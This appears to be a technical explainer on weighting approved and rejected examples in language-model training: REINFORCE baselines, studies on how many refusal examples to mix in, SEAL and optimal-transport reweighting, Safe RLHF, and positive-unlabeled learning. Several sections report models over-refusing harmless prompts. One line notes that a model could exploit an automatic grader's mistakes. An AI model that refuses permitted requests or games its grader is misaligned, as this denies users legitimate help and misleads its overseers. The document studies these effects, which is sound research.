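to the update. This is $d$ times the supervised fine-tuning update on all the old answers, good and bad. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) interprets the lower baseline in the same way. The added imitation keeps the model near answers whose quality the data can reveal, and Cao and colleagues prove what this is worth. Without the shift, their guarantee requires data that cover whatever any candidate model might write. With it, the trained model does nearly as well as any model whose answers the data cover well.

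The proof adds a KL term to the method and uses several answers to each prompt, but chat logs usually have only one per prompt. The shift the proof requires also shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of prompts.

When solutions are sampled from the current model, rewarding correct ones and penalising incorrect ones should have the same effect on average, since raising the share of correct solutions lowers the share of incorrect ones. The large differences that Zhu and colleagues found must therefore come from factors this average ignores. Each update uses a limited sample of solutions, and because the team made several updates on each batch, the later ones used slightly outdated solutions.

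Yet the age of the data can't be the whole explanation. Le Roux and colleagues also trained on old solutions, and their model was most accurate when correct ones had only 10% to 20% of the total weight. In one experiment, they kept a single correct solution to each problem and filled the rest of the training set with incorrect ones. After several rounds of training, accuracy on school maths problems was 79.6%, compared with 75.4% when the training solutions were drawn at random.

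The multiplier gradually reduces the weight of incorrect solutions, so old failures have less and less effect on training. Much the same would happen if the model were training on fresh answers and had stopped making those mistakes.

| Method | Source of the answers | Share of total weight on good answers | Does the push on a bad answer fade as it becomes unlikely? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric REINFORCE, shift −0.1 | Older copy of the model | 55% | No |
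| KTO's rule | Any log | 50% to 60% | Slowly |
| Tapered REINFORCE | Model before training | 10% to 20% | Yes, through the multiplier |
| Weighted REINFORCE, λ = 0.1 | Current model | 9% | Yes, through fresh sampling |

The first and last shares are for a problem that the model solves half the time. The pattern suggests that rejections can have most of the weight if their effect on the model fades as it stops giving the rejected answers, but that acceptances need at least half the weight if the effect doesn't fade. This comparison is only suggestive because the teams used different models and training lengths. A direct test would use one model and separately vary the age of the answers and how much the effect fades.

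Good and bad answers can influence training unequally even when their weights are equal. *ASymPO* (2026) points out that an answer's contribution to the loss is its weight multiplied by its negative log-probability. When old answers have become much more or less likely under the current model, the contributions of good and bad ones can differ in scale and no longer balance, which makes training unstable.

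### Difficulty and stage of training

Moving the baseline changes the balance differently on easy and hard problems. A shift of −0.1 gives correct solutions 1.2 times the total weight of incorrect ones on a problem solved half the time, but 2.1 times on a problem solved 10% of the time. Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Let Gains FADE* that this makes it unclear whether a method works because it favours successes or because it emphasises certain problems, so they varied the two separately while training models to write programs.

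To change only the balance between successes and failures, the researchers started from equal total weights for each problem and multiplied the weight of every failure by a constant. Favouring successes caused a collapse in entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next words. Favouring failures raised entropy, which helped when the model was settling on a few patterns too early, but too much weight on failures could block learning. In these runs, higher entropy was associated with less varied solutions. The multiplier was 2 to 3.3 for a model with 7 billion parameters and 1.25 for one with 32 billion. The researchers explain that a weaker model's successes are less worth copying.

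The rise in entropy seems to contradict the squeezing effect, which concentrates probability on the most likely answer. Decugis and colleagues attribute the difference to Adam, the standard optimiser, which rescales the step for each parameter. When training penalises some words, the words that the model never uses gain almost no probability under plain gradient descent, but under Adam they can all gain a similar amount. A heavy weight on rejections might therefore make a chat model refuse more often or make its language less coherent, depending partly on the optimiser.

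Difficulty mattered mainly in choosing which problems to emphasise. Concentrating on problems the model solved 25% to 40% of the time gave the best results over 100 attempts. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) also finds that weighting problems unequally helps, especially when training from scratch.

The best balance also changed during training. Decugis and colleagues recommend starting with equal total weights and giving failures more weight only when entropy falls below a target. A schedule that did this and shifted emphasis between harder and easier problems beat the best fixed weights on a programming benchmark. Stage of training may therefore explain part of the conflict, since Zhu and colleagues used a model specialised in mathematics and Arnal and colleagues used general ones. But the analysis excludes methods with a KL term or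 an implied reward, so it doesn't directly apply to KTO.

### From wrong solutions to harmful answers

The mechanics of these results don't depend on the subject, so repeating a rejection long after the model has stopped giving that answer should destabilise training on chat logs as much as training on maths solutions. The best balance between approvals and rejections is much less likely to carry over from one subject to another.

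A program that checks maths answers marks a refusal as a failure because it contains no correct answer, while a reviewer looking for harm marks it as harmless. If only failures are penalised, a model that learns to refuse maths problems will therefore score lower, but penalising only harmful answers can teach it to refuse everything. None of the benchmarks in these experiments would show whether a model refuses harmless requests too often.

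The main advantage of learning from failures in mathematics is that it preserves rare alternatives, which helps when one correct solution in 256 attempts counts as a success. When the goal is to avoid harm, the same training could also preserve rare harmful answers, and even one of those counts as a failure. If a model gives a harmful answer to a certain request 1% of the time, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one.

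A baseline based on the average reward can also make harmful answers more likely. Suppose all eight sampled answers to a prompt are harmful, each with a reward of −1. A shift of −0.1 puts the baseline at −1.1, so every harmful answer gets a weight of +0.1 and training makes it more likely. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) describes a similar failure without any shift. When most of the samples were bad, an average baseline rewarded those that were "bad-but-not-the-worst", and the model learned to write them. Raising the baseline helped, whereas Arnal and colleagues recommend lowering it for mathematics. A fixed baseline between −1 and 1 avoids the problem because it never gives a rejection a positive weight.

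Fresh harmful answers are also much harder to find than fresh wrong solutions. Zhu and colleagues generated 8,192 solutions per batch. At the start of training, about 3,000 of these would have been wrong, and a program could identify them immediately. At the running example's harm rate, a batch of that size would contain about 82 harmful answers. Reviewers as accurate as those in the example would have to read the whole batch to catch 25 of them, and would wrongly flag eight harmless ones. An automatic grader would be faster, but the model could learn to exploit its mistakes.

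A developer who wants a model to learn mainly from failures could make the task more like mathematics by also marking refusals of harmless requests as rejections. Harmful answers and needless refusals would then both lower the score, so the model could not easily avoid penalties by refusing everything.

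## How many safety examples to mix into helpful data

A developer can also teach a model to refuse without using rejected answers, by adding refusal demonstrations to the helpful examples in supervised fine-tuning. This training only raises the probability of the demonstrated answers, so it avoids the instability that comes from lowering the probability of rejected ones. The developer doesn't have to set an explicit weight for the refusals either, because changing the number of demonstrations has the same effect.

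### What the share of refusals controls

As with the weighted classifier, if the model can't tell a group of prompts apart, its loss on them is lowest when its probability of refusing equals the refusals' share of the group's total weight.

Suppose the developer in the running example pairs the 400 flagged prompts with refusals and uses the 99,600 unflagged answers as helpful examples. Refusals then make up 0.4% of the mix. To raise their share to 3%, the developer can either give each refusal a weight of 7.7 or keep only about 12,900 of the unflagged answers.

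The share of refusals varies widely between subjects. Of the 400 refusals, 240 concern chemistry or medicine, where there are only 4,980 helpful answers. With refusals weighted by 7.7, a model that recognised only the subject of a request would refuse 27% of questions about chemistry and medicine and 1.3% of all others. If refusals made up 9% of the mix, those rates would be about 55% and 4%. A real model can distinguish requests much better than that, but refusals and helpful answers still compete in the same way wherever it represents two prompts similarly.

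### The first dose-response study

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, directly measured the effect of the number of safety examples. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, a pretrained model without safety training, on 20,000 general instructions from the Alpaca dataset plus 100, 300, 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 safety examples, which made up 0.5% to 9% of the mix. The safety prompts came from conversations in which testers had tried to provoke harmful answers, and GPT-3.5 wrote the safe replies, most of which were refusals.

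The team tested the models on 100 malicious instructions, 178 requests for hateful statements, 100 harmful questions, and sets of similar or smaller size on controversial topics and physical safety. A separate model scored the harmfulness of each answer from 0 to 4. The team also used 50 prompts from an early version of a test called XSTest that were harmless but sounded dangerous, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?"

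The researchers read 50 answers to malicious instructions from the model trained without safety examples, and 44 were unsafe. Harm scores began to fall with 100 added safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 were enough for a large reduction. Scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed. Against an older OpenAI model, the model trained without safety examples won 30% of comparisons, and the models trained with them won 31% to 34%.

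With 2,000 safety examples, however, the model wrongly refused more than half of the XSTest prompts. The margin of error is about 14 percentage points because there were only 50 prompts, but over-refusal increased as more safety examples were added. The general benchmarks didn't detect this over-refusal because they contain few prompts that sound dangerous.

The wording of the safety examples mattered as well as their number. Some models learned from questions such as "How do I break into a house?" and others from instructions such as "Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house." The models trained on questions complied with unsafe instructions more often. A developer whose safety examples are all questions may therefore need more of them, or more varied ones.

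Bianchi and colleagues tested models with direct requests, not attempts to trick them, and used at most 2,000 safety examples. Their abstract recommends about 3% safety examples, or 600 in a set of 20,000. This is a useful starting point for similar models and data, but the experiment doesn't show that 3% is right for others.

### Choosing the examples

Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, asked whether choosing safety examples carefully could replace adding more of them. They drew on the same safety data and again used 20,000 Alpaca instructions, but trained Llama 2 7B. Their main method, behaviour-aware sampling, keeps only refusals of harmful requests and draws equally from different categories of harm.

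The table compares this method with random selection. The harm score again runs from 0 to 4, and the attack success rate is how often prompts designed to bypass refusals produced an unsafe answer.

| Safety examples | Share of mix | Harm score, random | Harm score, selected | Attack success, random | Attack success, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 2.37 | | about 58% | |
| 50 | 0.2% | 2.16 | 2.07 | 50.7% | 46.9% |
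| 100 | 0.5% | 1.84 | 1.59 | 38.7% | 31.4% |
| 150 | 0.7% | 1.48 | 1.19 | 27.4% | 20.4% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 0.95 | 0.80 | 14.4% | 11.9% |
| 500 | 2.4% | 0.64 | 0.61 | 8.7% | 7.8% |
| 1,000 | 4.8% | 0.57 | 0.53 | 7.1% | 6.3% |

With random selection, each of the first 250 safety examples lowered the harm score about 40 times as much as each of the last 500. Careful selection helped most at around 100 to 150 examples. At 500, random selection worked nearly as well, presumably because a random sample that large covers most categories. Over-refusal on XSTest increased with the number of safety examples.

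The abstract reports up to 41% less harm from 0.05% additional data. In the paper, the matching drop in the harm score, from 2.37 to 1.39, took 100 examples, or 0.5% of 20,000, so the abstract's 0.05% looks like a misplaced decimal point. This result came from a variant that chose refusals by their similarity to known examples of each harm. The variant scored 1.44 with 150 examples, slightly worse than with 100, so its result at 100 may be partly due to chance. Choosing 100 refusals at random reduced harm by 22%.

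Refusal demonstrations are also cheap to make. Pham and colleagues had a small OpenAI model rewrite about 3,000 unsafe answers as refusals for roughly 70 cents. Training on these refusals reduced attack success more than training on a mixture of safe answers. A developer with few flagged prompts can generate refusals easily, but still needs prompts that cover the relevant harms.

### When more safety data makes a model less useful

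The models in these two studies started with little or no safety training. Tan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Equilibrate RLHF*, began with Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B in versions that already followed instructions and refused many harmful requests. They used DPO on about 260,000 general examples and up to 60,000 safety examples. GPT-4 judged whether the answers were safe. The hardest test consisted of 10,000 difficult prompts from a search app. These are the results for Llama 3:

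| Training | Safety share | Safe answers, search app | Safe answers, WildChat | Benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | | 53.8% | 80.6% | 67.3% |
| DPO, 20,000 safety examples | 7% | 70.9% | 90.3% | 67.3% |
| DPO, 60,000 safety examples | 19% | 77.6% | 95.2% | 59.8% |
| Proposed method, 14,000 safety examples | 5% | 90.2% | 93.5% | 67.9% |

Tripling the safety data improved safety on both sets but lowered accuracy by 7.5 points on benchmarks such as multiple-choice exams and school maths. Tan and colleagues describe the model as overly cautious. Benchmark accuracy is only indirect evidence of that, because a model loses points whether it refuses a question or answers it wrongly. A test like XSTest would distinguish refusals from wrong answers.

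They illustrate the problem with acetaminophen (paracetamol) and acetomorphine (heroin). A model that doesn't know the difference can't reliably answer questions about one and refuse questions about the other. Training it on more refusals about heroin may then teach it to refuse a nurse's question about paracetamol. The model needs to learn what the words mean, which refusal demonstrations teach poorly.

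The proposed method divides safety data by the source of the danger. It uses 10,000 prompts with dangerous content but no ill intent, 3,000 with ill intent but no explicitly dangerous content, and 1,000 with both. Safety on prompts with ill intent levelled off after about 3,000 examples, while safety on prompts with dangerous content kept improving as the data grew. Letting the model look up information and check its own answer raised safety on prompts with dangerous content from 73% to 90%, which suggests that missing knowledge was part of the problem.

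The method also selects which words the model learns from. A reward model scores each word, and training uses only the better words of preferred answers and the worse words of rejected ones, so each word gets a weight of 0 or 1. On Qwen2, ordinary DPO with the 14,000 selected examples gave 75% safe answers on the search-app prompts, close to the 77% it gave with 60,000 less carefully chosen examples. Adding word selection raised the 75% to 90%. Selecting examples therefore saved a lot of data, but most of the improvement over training on 60,000 examples came from selecting words.

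### Why the best dose varies

The starting model makes a large difference. Pham and colleagues trained two versions of Llama 3, one with prior instruction training and one without, on the same 100 random safety examples. The version with instruction training had a harm score of 0.83, and the other had 1.80. Doubling the number of examples from 50 to 100 reduced the score by 0.45 for the version with instruction training and by 0.29 for the other. A few refusals may be enough to preserve a behaviour the model already has, while a model without instruction training must learn it from the start. But the comparison begins at 50 examples, so it doesn't show how harmful the two models would have been without any.

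The number of refusals needed also depends on how many other examples contradict them, not just on the total size of the dataset. If almost none of the 20,000 general instructions are harmful, few examples will contradict a few hundred refusals. But if the data contains 500 examples of harmful compliance, adding 100 refusals produces a refusal probability of only one in six for prompts the model can't tell apart.

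None of these results shows whether a developer should aim for a certain number of safety examples or a certain share of the mix. The 500 safety examples that worked for Bianchi and colleagues were 2.4% of their mix. Tan and colleagues used 28 times as many, but their share of the mix was only about twice as large. The two studies also used different models, losses and tests. Pham and colleagues caution that the effect of their examples may change with a much smaller or larger general dataset.

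### When a gain in safety is a gain in refusals

A model that refuses every request gives no harmful answers, but some measures of harm make refusals look even better than they are. Bianchi and colleagues scored harm with a model trained only on conversations in which testers tried to provoke harmful answers, and it often scored helpful answers to ordinary instructions as harmful. Retraining the scorer with 2,000 ordinary helpful examples largely corrected this, and measured harm still fell as the number of safety examples rose, so the main result holds. But Pham and colleagues used the original kind of scorer, so their harm scores may exaggerate the advantage of refusals over helpful safe answers.

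Part of the rise in Tan and colleagues' safety scores may reflect compliance with content rules that other developers would reject. In one of their examples, a user describes a stranger with a racial slur and asks how to stay safe. The approved answer is a refusal, and practical advice that repeats the slur counts as unsafe, although an answer could give the advice without the slur. In another example, a safe answer about Beijing in the 1980s leaves out a politically sensitive event.

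A developer can use the cost ratio to judge whether adding safety examples is worth the extra wrongful refusals. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 requests are harmful, as in the running example, and the attack success rates for random selection apply to them. Going from 250 to 500 safety examples prevents about 57 harmful answers. With a cost ratio of 50, this is worth up to 2,830 additional wrongful refusals, or 2.9% of harmless requests. Going from 500 to 1,000 prevents only 16 more, which is worth up to 790 refusals, or 0.8%. The second increase is a mistake if it raises over-refusal on real traffic by more than 0.8 percentage points.

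XSTest alone isn't enough to estimate that last figure, because its prompts sound much more dangerous than typical requests. If 2% of harmless traffic resembled XSTest and the model refused half of it, the model would wrongly refuse 990 requests, not 49,500. The developer needs to know both how often the model refuses such prompts and how common they are.

### Learning a weight for each example

Instead of adding refusals, a developer can reduce the weight of training examples that undermine safety. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, do this with bilevel optimisation, in which one optimisation problem contains another. In the inner problem, the model trains on the fine-tuning data with weights $w_j$. The outer problem looks for weights that make the resulting model fit a trusted safe dataset:

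$$\min_w\ \frac1M\sum_{i=1}^M \ell\big(\theta^*(w);z_i^{\text{safe}}\big),\qquad
\theta^*(w)=\arg\min_\theta\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^N w_j\,\ell(\theta;z_j).$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss, θ is the model's parameters, and the safe and fine-tuning datasets contain $M$ and $N$ examples. SEAL trains two copies of the model side by side, one on the weighted data alone and one on both the weighted data and the safe data, because solving the inner problem again for every possible set of weights would be far too slow. If an example has a loss of 1.5 under the first copy and 2.0 under the second, fitting the safe data has made it harder to fit, so SEAL lowers its weight. To save memory, the main experiments used a simpler version that assumes the loss under the first copy is close to zero.

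SEAL then ranks the examples by weight, discards the lowest-ranked ones and trains normally on the rest. In the main test, about 22,000 of 112,000 examples were potentially unsafe, and SEAL discarded almost the same number, 20% of the data. A developer who doesn't know how contaminated the data are would have to guess what percentage to discard.

GPT-4 compared answers from versions of Llama 3 8B trained in different ways with answers from a version that had only ordinary fine-tuning. On harmful prompts, it preferred the SEAL model's answers 69% of the time and those of a model trained with 2% to 3% added safety examples 64% of the time. Using both methods raised the rate to 77%. These percentages don't measure how much the share of harmful answers changed, because GPT-4 can also prefer one safe answer to another.

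In a control experiment on another model, however, keeping a random 20% of the data improved the average win rate on safety tests by 15.2 points, slightly more than the 14.5 points from keeping the 20% ranked highest by SEAL with a small helper model. The starting model had already learned to refuse, so training it on less data may have preserved more of that behaviour. Keeping the 80% ranked highest by SEAL worked much better than keeping a random 80%. On a harmless fine-tuning dataset, SEAL helped only slightly, and Shen and colleagues saw no advantage from adding safety examples.

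*Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning via Push-Pull Distributional Alignment* (2026) uses optimal transport, a way to measure how far apart two collections are. Imagine the weight on each training example as a pile of sand. The optimal transport distance is the least total effort needed to move the sand until it matches the safe collection, where effort is the amount moved times the distance between examples. The method, SOT, measures distance by how differently the original model represents two examples internally. It chooses weights that minimise

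$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{OT}(\text{data},\text{safe})-\lambda\,\mathrm{OT}(\text{data},\text{harmful}),$$

with λ set to 0.5. This moves weight towards examples that resemble the safe collection and away from those that resemble the harmful one.

With one safe and one harmful reference example, a training example at a distance of 0.2 from the safe one and 0.6 from the harmful one contributes $0.5\times0.2-0.5\times0.6=-0.2$ per unit of weight. One at a distance of 0.3 from both contributes zero, so the first gets more weight. With many reference examples, the weighted training examples have to match the whole safe collection, which discourages putting all the weight on a few that resemble only one safe reference example.

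The main tests used 5,000 training examples, 10% of them harmful. The safe collection had 50 trusted examples from the same task, and the harmful collection had 5,000 examples from another dataset. SOT kept the 4,000 training examples with the highest weights and used those weights again in training. The table shows an automated judge's harm scores for Llama 3.1 8B trained on general instructions (lower is better).

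| Method | Harm score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.426 |
| Added safety examples | 0.416 |
| SEAL | 0.361 |
| Random 80% of the data | 0.360 |
| SOT | 0.197 |
| SOT without discarding examples | 0.377 |
| SOT without weights in training | 0.205 |
| SOT with a general safe collection | 0.543 |

Discarding the worst examples accounts for nearly all of SOT's advantage, and the continuous weights add little. This fits Byrd and Lipton's finding that deleting examples can have a lasting effect while the effect of weighting them fades during training, although the SOT models trained for only two epochs. Adding safety examples barely helped here. If the team used the recommended 2% to 3%, there were at most 150 safety examples to counter 500 harmful ones.

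Replacing the 50 safe examples from the same task with general safe data made the model more harmful than ordinary fine-tuning did, while using a different set of harmful examples made almost no difference. A developer with few rejections can therefore take harmful examples from elsewhere, but the tests used thousands of them, and performance depended on having a broad collection.

### Raising the weight while harm exceeds a limit

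A reinforcement learning method can adjust the weight on harm during training. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, train one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm. They call the second score a cost. It is positive for answers the model classifies as harmful and negative for harmless ones. Training maximises the average helpfulness score $J_R$ while requiring the average cost to stay below a limit:

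$$\max_\theta J_R(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\theta)=\mathbb{E}[\text{cost}]+d\le0.$$

If $d$ is 3, the average cost must be at most −3. To enforce the limit, they subtract $\lambda J_C$ from the helpfulness objective. The number λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, is the weight on harm. After each training step, they update it with

$$\ln\lambda_{k+1}=\ln\lambda_k+\alpha\,\lambda_k\,J_C,$$

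where α controls how quickly the weight changes. In the third round of their experiment, λ started at 1, α was 0.04 and the limit was −3. Suppose the average cost is −1. Then $J_C$ is 2, and

$$\ln\lambda_1=0+0.04\times1\times2=0.08,\qquad \lambda_1=e^{0.08}\approx1.083.$$

Cost now has 52% of the weight and helpfulness has 48%, compared with 50% each before. If the average cost stayed at −1, λ would reach about 4 after ten updates, raising cost's share to 80%. If the average cost then fell to −4, $J_C$ would be −1 and the next update would reduce λ to 3.4. The developer chooses an acceptable level of harm, and training adjusts the weight on cost to meet it.

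Human raters found that the share of harmful answers on prompts chosen to test safety fell from 53% to 2.5% over three rounds of training. They also found the final model much more helpful than the original, so it hadn't learned to refuse everything. But each round added new prompts and new human labels, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to the multiplier.

A more direct test compared the changing multiplier used in the first round with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Weights of 5 or more reduced both harm and helpfulness, while weights of 0.5 or less increased both. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still did worse than the changing multiplier. Dai and colleagues attribute this to the multiplier falling once the model meets the limit, which prevents further training from sacrificing helpfulness for a small gain in safety.

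The developer still has to decide how many harmful prompts to include, because the limit applies to the average cost over all prompts. Suppose answers to harmful prompts have an average cost of 3 and answers to ordinary ones −5. If half the prompts are harmful, the overall average is −1 and λ rises. If only 10% are harmful, the average is −4.2 and λ falls, even though the model's behavior is the same. The average can also be low when a few answers are very harmful.

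*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF doesn't formally guarantee that the final model meets the limit, and replaces it with a limit that should hold with high probability. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes a fixed penalty instead of a changing multiplier. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and balances helpfulness against cost as the model generates text, so a developer could adjust the balance without retraining.

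### Refusals that the training mix does not cause

A deployed system may block a request for reasons unrelated to the share of refusals in its training data. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model, with strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards on Fable. If those safeguards block a request that Mythos would answer, removing refusal demonstrations from the training data won't unblock it. Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that Fable 5's biology safeguards still blocked areas such as virology and toxicology after Anthropic relaxed them in August 2026.

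*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that safeguards trigger in under 5% of sessions. This figure counts correct and mistaken triggers together and leaves out refusals that the model writes itself, so it doesn't measure the model's over-refusal rate. Tests of Mythos come closer to measuring the effect of training, because its safeguards are more permissive. Anthropic described Mythos 5.1's results on its standard safety evaluations as mixed compared with those of Mythos 5. To choose the share of refusal demonstrations, a developer needs to know how often the model gives harmful answers and how often it wrongly refuses when its separate classifiers are switched off.

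## Why an unflagged answer is not a safe answer

The helpful part of a training mix often consists of answers that nobody has flagged, and some of those are harmful. Positive-unlabeled learning deals with such data. The field calls the labeled class "positive," so when the labels are flags, a positive example is a harmful answer, and a false positive is a harmless answer that a classifier mistakes for a harmful one.

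Suppose for now that reviewers never flag a harmless answer. The log of 100,000 answers in the running example then contains 300 flagged answers, all harmful, and 99,700 unflagged ones, of which 700 are harmful.

### From the chance of a flag to the chance of harm

A developer can train a classifier to predict whether reviewers will flag an answer, because the log shows which answers they flagged. Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, showed how to turn this into a prediction of harm. They assume that every harmful answer has the same flagging probability $c$, whatever it is about. An answer $x$ gets a flag only if it is harmful and a reviewer catches it, so

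$$P(\text{flag}\mid x)=P(\text{harm}\mid x)\,P(\text{flag}\mid \text{harm},x)=c\,P(\text{harm}\mid x).$$

Dividing an answer's flag probability by $c$ gives its probability of harm. In the running example $c$ is 0.3, so an answer with a flag probability of 0.15 has a harm probability of 0.5. No answer can have a flag probability above 0.3, because reviewers miss 70% of even the most obviously harmful answers.

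The probability of a flag and the probability of harm rank answers in the same order, so a developer can use the flag classifier as it is to send the riskiest answers to a reviewer. Refusing answers above a threshold requires an adjustment. With a cost ratio of 50, the system should refuse when the probability of harm exceeds 1/51, which corresponds to a flag probability of 0.3/51, or 1/170. A developer who applied 1/51 directly to the flag probability would refuse only when the probability of harm exceeded 6.5%, as if the cost ratio were 14. By Elkan's rule, a threshold of 1/170 requires a weight of 169 on each flagged answer, rather than 50.

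The developer still has to find $c$. Elkan and Noto recommend averaging the classifier's flag probabilities over flagged answers held out from training. In an example with two overlapping clouds of points, this method estimated $c$ as 0.193 from only 20 labelled points, when the true value was 0.2. The developer could instead take the highest flag probability in the held-out data, but the estimate would then depend on a single answer.

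The recommended average is exactly right only if the content of every flagged answer makes it certain that the answer is harmful. Suppose half the flagged answers are of a kind that is always harmful and has a flag probability of 0.3, and the other half are of a kind that is harmful only half the time and has a flag probability of 0.15. The average is then 0.225, so the developer would estimate the harm rate as 0.3%/0.225, or 1.3%, instead of the true rate of 1%. The method also needs accurate probabilities, which large networks often don't produce without adjustment.

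Elkan and Noto also derived weights for training directly on the unflagged answers. The developer makes two copies of each, one labelled harmful and one labelled harmless, and divides a total weight of 1 between them. If $g$ is the flag probability, the harmful copy gets

$$w=\frac{1-c}{c}\cdot\frac{g}{1-g}.$$

If an unflagged answer has a flag probability of 0.15, its harmful copy gets a weight of 0.41. The weight is below 0.5 because the missing flag is weak evidence that the answer is harmless. Across the whole log, the weights of the harmful copies should add up to about 700, the number of harmful answers that reviewers missed.

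The original test of both methods used proteins. A specialist database supplied 2,453 labelled examples, and a general database supplied 4,906 unlabelled ones, of which 348 belonged in the specialist database. Both methods did better than the best earlier method.

### A loss that allows for missed harm

A developer can also correct the training loss itself. Let $h$ be the harm rate, $\ell_1$ the loss on an answer when its label is harmful, and $\ell_0$ the loss on the same answer when its label is harmless. With perfect labels, the average loss would be

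$$R=h\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}[\ell_1]+(1-h)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}[\ell_0].$$

Nobody has a list of harmless answers, so the second term is unknown. But the whole log is a mixture of the two classes, and labelling all of it harmless gives an average loss of

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{all}}[\ell_0]=h\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}[\ell_0]+(1-h)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}[\ell_0].$$

Solving this for the unknown term and substituting it into the first equation gives

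$$R=h\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}[\ell_1]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{all}}[\ell_0]-h\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}[\ell_0].$$

If reviewers are equally likely to flag any harmful answer, the flagged answers are a fair sample of the harmful ones, and we can estimate every term from them and the rest of the log. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that for any fixed classifier it is right on average.

To apply a cost ratio of 50, the developer multiplies the first term by 50. Each of the 300 flagged answers represents 3.33 harmful answers, so it gets a weight of 167 with the label "harmful", while each answer in the log gets a weight of 1 with the label "harmless". The last term also gives each flagged answer a weight of −3.33 with the label "harmless". Since the flagged answer is also in the log with a weight of 1, its net weight with that label is −2.33. Over all 300 flagged answers, these negative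 weights add up to −700, which cancels the 700 missed harmful answers that are wrongly labelled harmless in the log.

In *Analysis of Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2014), du Plessis, Niu and Sugiyama derived this kind of estimate for the number of errors. Exactly one of the two possible verdicts on a harmful answer, harmful or harmless, counts as an error, so the negative weight becomes an extra positive one. The total is 167 + 2.33, or about 169, the same weight that Elkan and Noto's result requires. Positive-unlabeled learning then reduces to ordinary cost-sensitive learning.

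Most training losses lack that symmetry, so using a positive weight in place of the negative one adds an unwanted penalty. Du Plessis and colleagues suggest subtracting the penalty or avoiding it with a symmetric loss. In a test on a pair of handwritten digits where 90% of the examples were positive, a classifier with a common asymmetric loss labeled every example positive, for an error rate of 9.9%. A symmetric loss reduced this to 1.8%. The penalty is proportional to the share of positives, so it does less damage when harm is rare. With 20% positives, the error rates on the same digits were 3.6% with the asymmetric loss and 1.9% with the symmetric one.

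### How the estimate falls below zero

The last two terms of the formula together estimate the loss on harmless answers. That loss can't be negative, but its estimate can, because one term is subtracted. A network can lower the estimate by making the loss $\ell_0$ on the flagged answers as large as possible.

Suppose a network memorises the 300 flagged answers, giving each a harm probability of 99.995%, and treats everything else as almost certainly harmless. Its loss for labelling a flagged answer harmless is then 10, and for any other answer, say, 0.001. The average over the log is

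$$0.003\times10+0.997\times0.001\approx0.031,$$

and subtracting $0.01\times10$ gives −0.069. If the network becomes more confident and the loss on flagged answers rises to 20, the estimate falls to −0.139. Training rewards this even though the network has learned nothing about the 700 harmful answers that reviewers missed.

A simple classifier can't give a flagged answer a high score without also giving high scores to similar unflagged answers, which raises the average loss over the log. A flexible model can memorise the flagged answers one by one, so the average loss over the flagged answers and the average over the log no longer move together.

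In 2017, Kiryo and colleagues proposed replacing the estimate with zero whenever it is negative:

$$R_{\text{nn}}=h\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}[\ell_1]+\max\big(0,\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{all}}[\ell_0]-h\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}[\ell_0]\big).$$

In practice, training computes these averages on small batches. When the second part is negative, the algorithm takes a step that raises it instead of ignoring it. The corrected estimate is slightly too high on average, because the correction removes only errors that make it too low. The correction also constrains only an average, so the network can still memorise some flags as long as that average stays above zero.

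### Where the harm rate comes from

Both the flag classifier and the corrected loss depend on a number that can't be determined from the log. In the running example, reviewers flagged 0.3% of answers. This could mean that 1% are harmful and reviewers catch 30% of them, or that 0.5% are harmful and reviewers catch 60%. An answer with a flag probability of 0.15 would have a harm probability of 0.5 in the first case and 0.25 in the second. Both explanations predict the same flags on the same answers.

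The log does put bounds on the harm rate. The rate is at least 0.3%, the share of answers that reviewers flagged. If some kind of answer has a flag probability of 0.3, reviewers must catch at least 30% of harmful answers, so the harm rate is at most 1%. Finding a single value requires a further assumption, usually that some kind of answer is always harmful. Elkan and Noto rely on this assumption when they treat the flag probability of every flagged answer as equal to $c$.

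The harm rate in ordinary traffic is harder to estimate when the flagged answers come from a separate source, such as paid testers. The number of flags is then no evidence of that rate, and nothing else in the two collections determines it without a further assumption.

Best-bin estimation uses the same assumption for separate collections. A classifier scores all the answers. For each threshold, the developer divides the share of the log scoring above it by the share of flagged answers scoring above it, then takes the lowest ratio as the estimated harm rate. If 0.6% of the log and 60% of flagged answers score above a threshold, the ratio is 1%. If harmless answers with high scores raise the log's share to 0.9%, the ratio becomes 1.5%. Harmless answers can only raise the ratio, so any error other than sampling error is an overestimate.

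Du Plessis and colleagues worked out what a wrong guess does. If the true harm rate is $h$ and the developer assumes $\hat h$, training behaves as though the harm rate were

$$\tilde h=\frac{2\hat h-h}{2\hat h-2h+1}.$$

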